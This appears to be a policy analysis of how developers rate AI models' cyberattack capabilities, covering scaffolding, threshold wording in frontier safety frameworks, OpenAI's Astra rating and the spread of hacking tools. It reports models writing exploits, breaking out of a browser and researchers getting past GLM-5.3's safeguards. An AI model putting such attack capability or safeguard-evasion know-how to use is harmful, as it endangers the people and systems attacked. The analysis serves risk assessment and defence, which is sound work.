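If a developer assumes more engineering than any likely attacker would use, it will restrict models unnecessarily. This hinders some defenders too, as OpenAI acknowledged when it limited access to Astra. Zhuo and colleagues argue that defenders need AI agents that can attack, so that they can predict how real attacks will unfold. They want these agents kept in audited test environments. Defenders also use models to analyse data about attacks, as Anthropic did extensively with Claude when it investigated GTG-1002.

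Defenders may also need more help than attackers do. Irregular notes that an attacker can concentrate on the weakest point, while a defender has to protect everything. A restriction that slowed both sides equally could therefore leave defenders worse off.

The trade-off can be written down. Let H be the additional harm that attackers would do if the developer released the model without restrictions, s the share of that harm that the restrictions would prevent, and D the value that defenders would lose because of them. Leaving other costs aside, the restrictions are worthwhile only if

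s × H > D.

Suppose the harm, H, is $10 billion and the damage done by the restrictions, D, is $1 billion. If the restrictions would stop 30% of the harm, they prevent $3 billion and are clearly worth it. If most of the harm would come from a state that can get around them, and they stop only 5%, they prevent $500 million, which is less than the damage they do. The rating could be accurate in both cases, because it describes how dangerous the model is, not how well the restrictions work.

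The size of D also depends on the safeguard. Limits on access can shut out defenders. Better protection for the weights costs the developer money and slows its staff, but it doesn't stop a hospital from using the model to find security holes in its own network. A developer worried mainly about state attackers could respond to a high rating by protecting the weights heavily while giving vetted defenders generous access.

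Over-rating may also put models with very different capabilities at the same level. Suppose three models score 10, 30 and 55 in a plain scaffold and 65, 80 and 95 in a state's engineered system, and the threshold for the top level is 60. None of them reaches the top level when tested in the plain scaffold, but all three do in the engineered system. If every new model gets the top rating, staff and customers will soon treat it as routine. The developer will also have no higher level for a much more dangerous model later.

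The scores of 65, 80 and 95 distinguish the three models, and the developer loses that information only by giving all three the same rating. Raising the threshold to 75 would separate the model that scored 65 from the other two, but it would be a mistake if a score of 60 means that a state could use the model to cause severe harm. In that case, all three models would deserve the top rating, and the developer should add another level above it.

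## What current rating rules say about tools, effort and human help

Whether a state's engineered system counts towards a rating depends partly on how the developer words its thresholds. Each threshold describes an ability, and some also describe the person who would benefit from it. If that person is a novice, a result that only a government agency could get is irrelevant to the threshold. The wording can also determine whether the model may use tools and how much people may help it.

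### Which attackers the thresholds cover

The Frontier Model Forum collected the thresholds its six members were using in January 2026. The table paraphrases the ones most relevant to hacking. It also includes Tier 2 of OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which describes nearly the same ability as OpenAI's High threshold but names an attacker.

| Threshold | Attacker named | Ability | Wording on tools or human help |
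|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled, for example with an undergraduate's knowledge of hacking | Finding valuable new flaws and automating their exploitation | Help must go beyond public research and tools |
| Anthropic | None | Greatly enhancing or automating sophisticated, destructive attacks | None |
| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | None | Enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale | None |
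| Meta, Cyber 1 | None | Taking over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish | Attack is automated |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | None | Finding and reliably exploiting critical unknown flaws before defenders can fix them | Attack is automated |
| Microsoft, High | Low to medium skill | Highly disruptive or destructive attacks | None |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low skill, or expert and well-resourced | Exploiting major flaws (low skill), or new strategies against hardened targets (expert) | None |
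| OpenAI, High | None | Removing bottlenecks that limit the scale of cyber operations | Automation is one route |
| OpenAI, Tier 2 | Small organisations | Much the same as High | Automation is one route |
| OpenAI, Critical | None | Exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or new kinds of attack on hardened targets | Model has tools; no human intervention, or only a high-level goal |

The Forum sees the companies converging on two concerns: a model that lets people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and an AI that carries out whole attacks by itself. The companies mostly leave out expert, well-resourced attackers. The Forum suggests that these attackers may gain less at first and may pay more attention to international norms, though it accepts that they could do great harm.

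When a threshold names an attacker, engineered performance matters only if that attacker could obtain the engineered system. The moderately skilled attacker in Amazon's threshold couldn't build a system like ARTEMIS, but anyone can download the AI Cyber Challenge finalists' systems. Amazon therefore has to judge whether someone with an undergraduate's knowledge could get one running. If a security company keeps its platform on its own servers and vets its customers, this attacker can't use it, so a model's score inside that platform shouldn't affect Amazon's rating.

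Amazon also counts only what the model adds to public research and tools, so a comparison of results with and without the model should include a public scaffold in both cases. Otherwise the difference would include help that anyone could already download.

Microsoft's Critical level is the only one in the table that mentions "a well-resourced and expert actor". Such an attacker could build or buy almost any system, so a test with a plain scaffold can't show that a model is below that level. The next level down, High, is about attackers with low to medium skill. A model might give novices no useful help but let a state devise new ways into hardened targets, using a system that took specialists a year to build. That model would reach Critical without reaching High. An evaluator who checked the levels in order and stopped when the model fell short of High would miss that it was Critical.

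Google DeepMind refers to expected harm without specifying an attacker. On a natural reading, this means weighting the extra damage each attacker would do with the model in the system by the probability that they have the system. If there is a 10% chance that a hostile state has a suitable system, and the model would let it do an additional $20 billion of damage, that adds $2 billion to the expected harm. This is a sensible way to account for engineered systems, but the evaluator has to estimate both numbers, and earlier sections showed that there is little evidence for either.

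Thresholds for automated attacks, such as Meta's, do not specify an attacker because the AI is supposed to carry out the attack. But someone still has to set up the AI, and a state can do that better than a novice. Whether engineering should count under these thresholds therefore depends on how much human preparation an attack can involve and still be called automated.

None of these thresholds specifies how much work an evaluator must do before concluding that a model does not meet it. The Forum recommends that developers combine several kinds of evidence, but it admits that nobody knows which combination is enough. It describes evaluators giving models hacking tools to test the upper bound of the harm the models could cause. OpenAI regards the result of such testing as a lower bound. Both can be right, since an evaluator may try to find the most a model can do and not succeed.

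### How hard OpenAI has to try

Section 3.1 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) requires the company to elicit a model's abilities. OpenAI's tests should approximate "the full capability that the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract". Its methods include using "the best presently-available scaffolds", and it aims to approximate the high end of what attackers can be expected to bring out.

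These are different standards. Suppose a skilled criminal group could get a model to solve 8 of 20 tasks, the best available scaffold OpenAI can find solves 10, and a state's private system would solve 15. Testing with OpenAI's scaffold is more than enough if the adversary is the criminal group, but it misses a third of what the state could do. The wording also leaves unclear who must be able to use a scaffold for it to count as available. A security company's private platform exists, for example, but OpenAI may have no way to use it.

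OpenAI's 2025 framework gives little indication of who the adversary is. Its explanation of the Critical threshold mentions "unilateral actors", a term that could describe one person or one government, who might hack military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is clearer, stating that the company considered both well-resourced actors and smaller operations when planning Astra's safeguards. Its scenarios include an exploit that spreads by itself through a widely used system, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into international finance that costs billions of dollars.

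If OpenAI's threat model includes well-resourced actors and its tests should approximate everything the adversary could extract, OpenAI has committed to approximating a well-resourced attacker's engineering. Because the rating exists to trigger the safeguards, it would be hard to argue that the system card's threat model applies only to safeguards and that capability tests may assume a weaker adversary. Neither document gives a number of expert hours or an amount of money, so outsiders can't easily check whether OpenAI has done enough.

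OpenAI also adjusts its testing to the access it expects attackers to have. For example, if it plans to release a model's weights, it should test what the model could do after further training. This approach doesn't cover a government that steals weights OpenAI meant to keep private and then trains the model further.

Section 3.2 requires OpenAI to assess frontier models, any agentic system that substantially advances the capability frontier (even one used only inside the company), and major changes to how an existing model can be used, such as letting customers train it further. OpenAI therefore can't exclude a result merely because it came from a system and not a bare model. But this rule applies to OpenAI's own deployments. If XBOW builds a better platform around an OpenAI model, the relevant commitment is OpenAI's weaker promise in section 3.1 to watch for new elicitation techniques and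 reassess its evaluations "as needed".

### What a low score can rule out

OpenAI describes any one round of elicitation as a lower bound in both frameworks, and this should affect how it treats a low score. An evaluator can safely conclude that a model is below a threshold only if

measured score + largest plausible elicitation gap < threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 60 and the model scores 30. If better engineering could add at most 20 points, the model is safely below the threshold, but engineering might add more. On one network, ARTEMIS scored 2.7 times as high as a simpler scaffold with the same model, and the same ratio here would raise 30 to 81. The ratio may not hold on another test, but the evaluator needs some estimate of how much engineering could add to judge whether 30 is safely below the threshold.

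Section 3.3 doesn't require such a figure. If a model scores below the levels that OpenAI set in advance for its automated tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend nothing further. It can also ask for a deeper investigation. OpenAI could in principle set those levels low enough to allow for the gap, but the framework doesn't explain how the company chooses them.

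In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI adds that it incorporates "appropriate safety margins" when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. For example, it may treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it can't rule that out, even without direct evidence. OpenAI did something similar when it tightened its controls on Astra before rating it Critical. The margin depends on the judgement of whoever applies it. A panel that expects specialists to add very little to a model's performance will rule out a crossing much sooner than one that has seen what a good scaffold can do.

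OpenAI uses a numerical correction for refusals. It reports that Astra scored 63% on one biology test, and that counting every refusal as a correct answer raised the score to 90%, above the experts' 80%. This correction overstates Astra's knowledge, but the true score is very unlikely to be higher than 90% under the same test conditions.

The same method wouldn't work for engineering, because an evaluator can count the questions a model refused but not the successes a better scaffold would have produced. Treating every failed hacking task as a success would give every model a perfect score. To get a useful upper estimate, the evaluator needs evidence of how much engineering improves the scores of similar models on similar tasks.

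### What the model has to add

A rating can describe everything an attacker could do with a model or only what the model adds. Amazon's wording clearly refers to the latter. OpenAI's wording is less clear because it addresses existing tools in two places.

The first is OpenAI's test for which kinds of harm to track. It tracks a harm only if attackers couldn't already cause it without frontier AI, using existing tools such as those available in 2021. A known harm also counts as new if frontier AI makes it possible on a larger scale, at a lower cost or for a less capable attacker. OpenAI therefore has grounds to count a model's help in making a state's operations faster or cheaper, even if the state learns nothing new from the model.

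The choice of 2021 as the baseline affects how much of an engineered system's score counts. Suppose an older language model scores 40 in an excellent scaffold, and a new model scores 70 in the same scaffold. If the older system is public, Amazon would subtract the 40. Against the 2021 baseline, which excludes frontier AI, the whole 70 could count, except for whatever the scaffold's conventional tools can do alone. OpenAI uses this baseline to choose its categories and includes it in its biological weapons threshold but not in its cyber thresholds, so it isn't clear how an evaluator should treat the 40.

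The second place is section 4.3, on marginal risk, which allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm the release and judge that weakening its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI's model keeps the same rating even if its safeguards are weakened.

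OpenAI also sets different harm thresholds in its two documents. The threshold in the Frontier Governance Framework is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, so many more attackers could plausibly reach it. OpenAI could reasonably leave a criminal group out of its planning under the Preparedness Framework but may need to include that group, and its engineering, under the Frontier Governance Framework.

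### Help built in beforehand and help during the attack

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical threshold if it meets either of two conditions. Under the first, a "tool-augmented model" finds unknown flaws of every severity level in many hardened, critical systems and turns them into working exploits "without human intervention". Under the second, the model devises and carries out new kinds of attack on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal".

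"Tool-augmented" at least means that a model can reach the threshold even if it fails without tools. But OpenAI doesn't define the term, and the tools could be anything from an ordinary debugger to a platform that took specialists years to build. When OpenAI announced Astra's rating, it listed both conditions without the term. It probably just shortened the text, since the term still appears in the Frontier Governance Framework. The announcement then said the rating means that Astra can do these things "with the right tools and access".

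"Without human intervention" is harder to interpret. On one reading, only help given during the attack counts as intervention. On the other, so does expertise that specialists put into the system beforehand. The two readings give different answers for several kinds of help:

| Help from a person | Intervention if only help during the attack counts | Intervention if help built in beforehand also counts |
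|---|---|---|
| Writing software that checks whether an exploit works | No | Yes |
| Writing a general guide to common programming mistakes | No | Yes |
| Putting the location of the flaw into the system in advance | No | Yes |
| Telling the model during the attack where to look | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping the model from following a dead end | Yes | Yes |

The first reading fits the text better. "Intervention" usually means stepping into something already under way. The threshold also explicitly allows tools, and people put expertise into every tool they make. OpenAI uses the same phrase in its Critical threshold for biological weapons, where people may connect the model to laboratory equipment and the model must then complete the work "without human intervention". If the knowledge engineers put into that equipment counted as intervention, no model could meet this part of the biological threshold.

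The model itself raises a similar problem. Much of its hacking knowledge comes from text that security experts wrote. If all earlier expertise counts as human help, then the training data counts too, and no AI attack is free of human help. A supporter of the second reading could count only the expertise that engineers put into the system around the model. That rule is workable, but the result would depend on where the knowledge is stored. A guide to common programming mistakes would be human help if the scaffold supplied it, but not if the model had memorised it during training.

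The first reading has its own problem, which is that it allows hints that give away the answer. If an engineer writes the location of a flaw into the scaffold on Monday and starts the system on Tuesday, nobody intervenes in the attack, but the model didn't find the flaw by itself. The second condition handles such cases fairly well, because a model given the location of the flaw has more than a high-level goal. The first condition relies on the word "many" to exclude them. Hints about one browser don't help with a different operating system, so the engineers would have to write new ones for every target.

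It therefore makes more sense to ask whether people knew the target when they supplied the help than whether the attack had already begun. A checker that works on any web application is a tool, while a note about one application's login page is help with that attack, even if someone wrote it a month before the attack. An evaluator can apply this distinction using the earlier test of running the system on targets its builders have never seen. OpenAI doesn't make this distinction explicitly, but doing so would keep both "tool-augmented" and "without human intervention" meaningful.

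Engineers will still sometimes build tools for a whole class of targets, such as browsers that use the same component. These tools might work on a dozen products and fail on everything else. OpenAI doesn't specify how many systems count as "many", so whether a dozen closely related products qualify is a matter of judgement.

OpenAI's public explanations are also looser than its threshold. Its *Safety overview* (2026), published when Astra launched, describes the model as working "without a person guiding each step". An attack in which a person guides a few steps would fit that description but not the threshold. In GTG-1002's campaign, for example, the operators did not guide each step but still approved the main ones.

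### What the Astra rating rested on

In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the Preparedness Framework again before any of its models became Critical. On 18 August 2026, it said it still planned a revision to bring its safeguards for training and deployment together. Two weeks later, it rated Astra Critical using the same two conditions as in 2025. Neither *Path to Astra* nor the *Safety overview* mentions a new version, so OpenAI apparently made the decision before the revision was ready.

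Under the 2025 text, OpenAI must also halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified the safeguards such a model requires. OpenAI paused some of Astra's training for two weeks and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It then described the safeguards it had adopted and judged them sufficient for release. These steps may satisfy the rule, depending on whether safeguards chosen for one model count as a general standard. Either way, OpenAI's reading of the threshold can affect whether it may continue developing a model.

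The most important evidence for the rating came from sessions with experts in which Astra attacked a browser and an operating system. OpenAI reports that Astra ran in the standard version of Codex at a very high reasoning setting, with web access and up to 64 sub-agents. It had the targets' source code, working copies of the software, and common research tools such as debuggers and disassemblers, which turn a compiled program back into readable instructions. OpenAI calls this a minimal research environment.

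The experts supervised for safety and checked the results, but OpenAI didn't allow them to share knowledge or ideas with Astra or to steer its research. The company contrasts this with ordinary AI-assisted research, in which a person suggests which part of a program to attack and stops the model from pursuing dead ends. These are all forms of help during the work, so OpenAI seems to have designed the test with the first reading in mind.

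Astra broke out of the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. It seems fairer to treat this request as a second task with a new goal than as an intervention, because the experts were correcting their own mistake about the target, and OpenAI doesn't report that they suggested how to get past those protections. On the operating system, Astra took less than 12 hours to go from limited access to greater control of the machine.

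The two readings of "without human intervention" give nearly the same result here. Nobody guided Astra during the attacks, apart from the request about the official release, and specialists had not spent months building hacking knowledge into the system around it. Codex is a general coding agent, and debuggers and disassemblers are standard tools. Astra did have web access, so it could have read what human experts had published about similar flaws, and a strict critic could object to that. But attackers can read the same pages, so a test without web access would understate what they could do.

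The Astra rating therefore doesn't depend on assuming that an attacker has a state's engineering resources. An attacker with the same version of Astra wouldn't need a specialist team to recreate the set-up, though they would need money. If all 64 sub-agents had run for the full 41 hours of the browser test, they would have used 2,624 agent-hours. OpenAI doesn't say how many sub-agents were active, so the actual total could be far lower. It doesn't give the cost either.

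The safeguards would be the larger obstacle for an attacker. In a separate evaluation of defensive work, Astra completed 92% of requests to write exploits that demonstrate a flaw when it had Daybreak Blue access, but the default version completed only 2.4%, so a rating based on the default version would have mostly measured refusals.

Other tests provided wider but less direct evidence. The table compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated High:

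| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how compiled programs operate without their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% |
| Sandbox Bench | Break software inspired by OpenAI's internal systems | 10 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | Find and exploit flaws in real software and hardware | 86 of 226 | 34 of 226 |
| CyScenarioBench (Irregular) | Complete long attack tasks at least once | 9 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

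SRE-Bench is relevant because OpenAI gave Astra source code in the expert-led sessions, while attackers often have only the compiled program. Astra's nearly perfect score suggests that missing source code wouldn't stop it, although understanding a program is easier than breaking a hardened one. Sandbox Bench is closer to the threshold in one respect, since the software's makers had known about only one of the flaws. But OpenAI doesn't rely on these programs as its main defence, and surrounds them with other protections.

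ExploitBench, on which Astra got its perfect score, is weaker evidence that a model can work without help. For each of its 41 flaws, the model receives a short description and the programmers' fix, so people have already found the flaw and the model only has to exploit it. In one case Astra couldn't exploit the flaw it had been given, so it recalled a different known flaw and used that. This illustrates why OpenAI suspected that training data had inflated the score.

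The weakest part of the case is the conclusion about "many" hardened systems, which involves some extrapolation from a small number of successes. OpenAI's experts tested a browser and an operating system, but OpenAI names neither, so outsiders can't judge how well protected they were. Irregular's successful attacks covered a wider range of targets, including browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases, and some used previously unknown flaws, but none succeeded against a fully hardened target. The two sets of results don't contradict each other, because Irregular tested different targets and, unlike OpenAI's expert-led sessions, its tests had no public internet access.

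That extrapolation is defensible if these results are a lower bound. Both reported attempts succeeded with a general-purpose scaffold, so a determined attacker could probably succeed against other hardened targets. OpenAI doesn't report whether its experts tried other targets and failed, and with only two cases, any such failures would matter a great deal.

The rules on engineering were easy to apply to Astra because it succeeded with so little engineering. A success in a simple system shows that a model can do the task. The rules are harder to apply to a model that fails in a simple system but succeeds in an elaborate one. GPT-5.6 Sol, which exploited 166 flaws in OpenAI's Linux harness, may be an example.

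These results don't show that Sol is Critical, because Linux is only one system and they don't establish that Sol could get past the protections on a hardened installation. If Sol used the same harness, with no changes for each target, to break into a dozen hardened systems by itself, its rating would depend on what counts as human intervention. If only help during the attack counts, there would be a strong case for rating Sol Critical. If the engineers' work on the harness also counts, Sol could remain High. The first reading fits OpenAI's wording better, but the company has not yet published a rating that depends on this choice.

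## How the answer changes as models improve and tools spread

A model that fails in a simple system but succeeds in an elaborate one is hard to rate. This may not last, because the months of engineering behind an elaborate system can stop being a barrier in two ways. A newer model may do with a plain scaffold what an older one could do only in the elaborate system. And once an elaborate system exists, its builders can sell or publish it, or someone can copy it, so the next user has to do almost none of the original engineering.

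### What a plain scaffold can do now

In June 2025, Anthropic reported that general-purpose models could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of machines if they had a specially built toolkit. By April 2026, the company's best-known results came from a much simpler setup. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran Mythos in Claude Code, inside an isolated container with the program under test and its source code. They gave it a one-paragraph prompt to find a vulnerability. Claude ranked the files by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws, and each agent started on a different file. A final agent judged whether each reported flaw was real and mattered.

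A thousand runs of this setup on OpenBSD cost under $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found this flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to look for flaws overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning.

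Much of this comes from the model. When Carlini and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on known Firefox flaws, Mythos wrote 181 working exploits, whereas Opus 4.6 had written two in several hundred attempts.

The search could be simple partly because the team mostly looked for memory errors. A standard tool detects these very reliably, so the team didn't have to build checkers like XBOW's. They also knew this type of flaw well, and professional contractors checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers. In some cases, researchers built further scaffolds so that Mythos could turn flaws into exploits without human help. Carlini and colleagues don't say how much work that took.

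*Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) compares models in the same ExploitBench harness, with up to 300 turns per attempt. Mythos used 21 of the 41 flaws to make the V8 browser component run Mythos's own code, and no other model in that harness succeeded with any of them. The only other model on the leaderboard to succeed did so for 2 of the 41, using a proprietary scaffold. On this task, a stronger model in a plain harness did far better than a weaker one in a private scaffold. The paper doesn't report how Mythos would do in the private scaffold, so the comparison can't show whether scaffolds matter less for stronger models.

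Mythos may not be necessary for some of the work. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* describes a replication effort by Vidoc Security, which used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, an open coding agent. The Decoder counts this as evidence against Mythos being unique. If that's right, it strengthens the case that a plain scaffold can be enough, though it also weakens Anthropic's claims for Mythos.

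### Cheaper models and groups of agents

The security company XBOW tested models in several price ranges between January and July 2026 for its *Mid-Year 2026 AI Model Security Research Report*. CyberScoop's *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* summarises the findings, published in August. Six months earlier, cheaper models had struggled with moderately complex tasks and tended to get lost on long ones. Now they can mostly complete such tasks. Their low price also lets users run them for longer, and Albert Ziegler, XBOW's head of AI, says they can then overtake a frontier model.

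Suppose an expensive model succeeds half the time at $20 an attempt, and a cheap one succeeds a fifth of the time at $4. $20 buys five attempts with the cheap model, which gives a 67% chance of at least one success if the attempts are independent. But if the cheap model fails every time because it loses track of the task, as it might have six months earlier, more attempts won't help.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that a 100-million-token run on the 32-step corporate intrusion cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than the older Sonnet 4.5.

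XBOW's evidence shows that a good platform can now succeed with a less expensive model. It doesn't show that platforms have become unnecessary, because XBOW tests models inside its own platform. XBOW's *The Rise of Affordable Models* still ranks Mythos well above GLM-5.2, but argues that an attacker only needs a model that finds one working exploit before the search costs too much. The company also found that access to the live application mattered more than access to its source code, and that even Mythos did much worse without live access. The scaffold gives a model that access.

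*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test of a different kind of engineering. Researchers gave 45 agents the same prompt, a virtual machine each and a shared forum, and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which were new and valid. Using Mythos, this group found 266 vulnerabilities with 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 with 6.5 million tokens.

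The group found about 10 vulnerabilities per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core directories that the independent agents were limited to. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable per token. So most of the group's advantage probably came from its freedom to search where flaws were easier to find.

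Only 12 vulnerabilities appeared in both sets, so an evaluator who used only one method would have missed many that the other found. The model also mattered. A coordinated group running Opus 4.8 found 41 vulnerabilities, less than a sixth of what the Mythos group found, though the two groups may not have used the same number of tokens.

### Where people and harnesses still matter

Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (May 2026) reported that security companies with early access to Mythos and GPT-5.5 consistently got the best results when experienced researchers guided the work and checked the findings. Palo Alto Networks found 75 flaws, compared with its usual 5 to 10 a month, but about 30% of the models' reports were false positives. That rate fell as the company trained the model on the environment it was searching. Cisco wrote that plausible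 but wrong claims were common enough to make unreviewed output worthless. It got better results by having the system make checkable claims and then check them.

These companies sell security expertise, so they have a reason to emphasise it. They were also defending their own products, so they had to sort through every report, whereas an attacker can stop at the first flaw that works. Lee Klarich of Palo Alto Networks told Axios that attackers would have less to learn, because they already understand how to exploit software. That may be true of skilled attackers, but not of novices.

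A good harness might still add a lot to a very strong model, but the evidence is mixed. In XBOW's tests, Mythos depended heavily on access to the live application, which a harness has to provide. In Anthropic's study, though, letting Mythos agents coordinate made little difference per token within the same directories.

The amount of engineering needed for any given task is falling quickly. It's less clear whether the amount engineering can add to the best model's score is also falling.

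Model improvement and the spread of tools both matter for ratings. Capability thresholds stay fixed, so if models keep improving, one will eventually reach a given threshold in a plain scaffold, as Astra did. Engineering matters most for the models just before that one. If one of them scores high in an elaborate system, that may be an early sign of what the next model will do in a plain scaffold.

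### When models write the scaffold

In Anthropic's experiment, the agents built their own tools and came to specialise in particular kinds of vulnerability without being assigned roles. Even in the simpler Mythos setup, Claude chose which files to search first, which an engineer might otherwise have written a program to do. In earlier projects, models wrote most of Fuzzing Brain's code, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues produced a scaffold by having a model rewrite it repeatedly.

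Models now write substantial parts of their own scaffolds, but there's little evidence about how good those parts are. Anthropic doesn't report how much the agents' tools contributed to the 266 vulnerabilities. Measuring that would take another run in which the agents could search and communicate but not build tools. In a separate experiment, Anthropic asked groups of agents to build a fantasy game together. The games were bad whether the agents organised themselves or worked in a structure designed by humans, with either assigned roles or a designated chief executive.

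Experts can still speed up the engineering. David Slater, co-founder of the security company Armadin, told Axios that extra training and human expertise had enabled his company's agents to surpass every public cyber benchmark within four weeks (*AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests*). This is a company's claim about its own product, and Slater considers those benchmarks useless, but it suggests that work described as "months of engineering" may sometimes take weeks.

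Scaffolds written by models undermine the argument for crediting the engineers. If the model built the tools from a one-paragraph prompt, the experts contributed very little, and the model's skill at building tools is part of what the evaluator is measuring. Model-written scaffolds also remove most of the uncertainty about OpenAI's phrase "without human intervention", because tools that a model builds during its own attack aren't human help, even if help that people provide beforehand counts as intervention.

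Credit is harder to assign when one model builds the scaffold and another runs in it. Suppose a strong hosted model writes a scaffold that raises a weak, downloadable model's score from 10 out of 50 tasks to 30. The strong model deserves much of the credit, but anyone with a copy of the scaffold can now use it to get the weak model to 30. The weak model's developer has to consider that score when choosing safeguards. The strong model's developer should also test whether its model can make other models more dangerous.

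Scaffolds that models write for themselves could make an evaluator's job easier. Anthropic found that agents running the same model often make the same choices. In one run, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a branch of their code the same name. If agents also tend to design similar tools, an evaluator who lets a model build its own scaffold will get something close to what an attacker using the same method would get. The only cost would be the tokens. The evaluator still won't learn what a specialist could add, because the agents may all miss the same ideas.

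### What the next user pays

The difficulty of building an engineered system protects only against attackers who would have to build it themselves. Suppose a platform takes 2,000 expert hours to build and a copy takes 20 hours to install. A rating based on an attacker with 200 hours should exclude the platform while it's private and include it once it's public, because the attacker can then do much more with the same model and the same 200 hours.

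Builders have good reasons to publish such work. The AI Cyber Challenge systems are public, and Cheng and colleagues released the harness and data for SCONE-bench, which tests whether models can find and exploit flaws in smart contracts, programs that control money on a blockchain. In Anthropic's simulations, Mythos took $35 million from contracts in an updated version of the test. Cisco also published its Foundry Security Spec, an open-source blueprint for using advanced models in security work. A blueprint saves less effort than a working system because someone still has to build the system, though coding agents can now do some of that work.

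Defenders and researchers released all of these, so the releases are little evidence of how often attackers pass finished systems to one another. Someone who copies a system still has to pay for computing and keep the software working, and may lack the judgement to check its results. A company that keeps its platform on its own servers can also refuse customers, while the builder of a published system can't control who uses it.

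Reuse also means that the engineering may be finished before the model exists. Anyone who already has a platform can put a new model into it on the day of release, so the model could reach engineered performance within hours instead of months. This doesn't always work; Incalmo produced no findings with GPT-5 because its plan was too rigid. But XBOW's and OpenAI's model swaps show that a new model can greatly improve an existing system.

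A new model with a modest score by itself could improve an existing system by filling the one role that the system does badly. XBOW, for example, uses several models at once because one is better at writing exploits, another at checking them, and a third at reconnaissance. An evaluator who tests each model separately would miss this improvement.

### Ratings with a date on them

A developer rates a model on a particular day, but other people keep improving the systems around it. According to Axios, AISI noted in May 2026 that a large jump in capability doesn't always require a new model, since using more computing power on an existing one can be enough.

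The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated the doubling time of cyber capabilities at eight months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026, and that Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend. These estimates track the best models over time, so they don't show how quickly a single model's rating goes out of date. That rating would become too low if the model performed better as people built better systems around it, and measuring this improvement would require testing an old model again in new scaffolds.

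The developer therefore has to allow for improvements that haven't happened yet, so the earlier test for ruling out a threshold becomes

best score attainable today + improvement before the developer can next act < threshold.

Suppose the threshold is 60, the best score anyone could get from the model today is 40, and better systems add 3 points a month. The model will cross the threshold in the seventh month. If it stays on the developer's servers and the developer checks it every three months, it will score 49 at the first check and 58 at the second. The developer can still tighten access at the second check, but the third would be too late. If the developer has published the weights, the model will cross the threshold in the same month, but the developer will have no way to tighten access.

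The developer of a hosted model can raise its rating, monitor use more closely, limit access or withdraw the model. It can also bring a model back, as Anthropic had done with Fable 5 by July 2026. None of these options undoes past attacks or helps if someone has stolen the weights. AISI writes that these options are "lost permanently" once a developer publishes weights, because anyone can copy the model, remove its safeguards and run it unmonitored. The developer can still announce a higher rating, which would warn defenders but wouldn't restrict anyone.

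In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with downloadable weights. In May, Cheng and colleagues had expected models at Mythos's level to become widely available in 6 to 12 months. GLM-5.3 reached that level on some tests about four months after Mythos was announced. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 produced working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos. A smaller version combined two known flaws into one exploit in eight hours, at a cost of $20.40 and with 20 minutes of a researcher's attention.

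Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that it completed 3 of 13 multistage attacks in Irregular's tests, while Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical set. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind the leading American systems.

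Z.ai added safeguards, including monitoring, screening of risky requests and training to refuse malicious tasks. Baptista and Chen report that critics say these become harder to enforce once other people can alter the model or combine it with outside tools. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has an interest in this comparison. But Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 didn't refuse any of the offensive tasks it was given.

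The rating for published weights doesn't have to account for future engineering indefinitely, because an old model adds little once attackers can download a better one. AISI found that the leading downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. If that pace continues, most of the added danger from a particular set of weights might come within about a year of release. The developer should still count the harm during that period, because if every developer assumed that a competitor would soon publish something better, none would count the harm from its own release.

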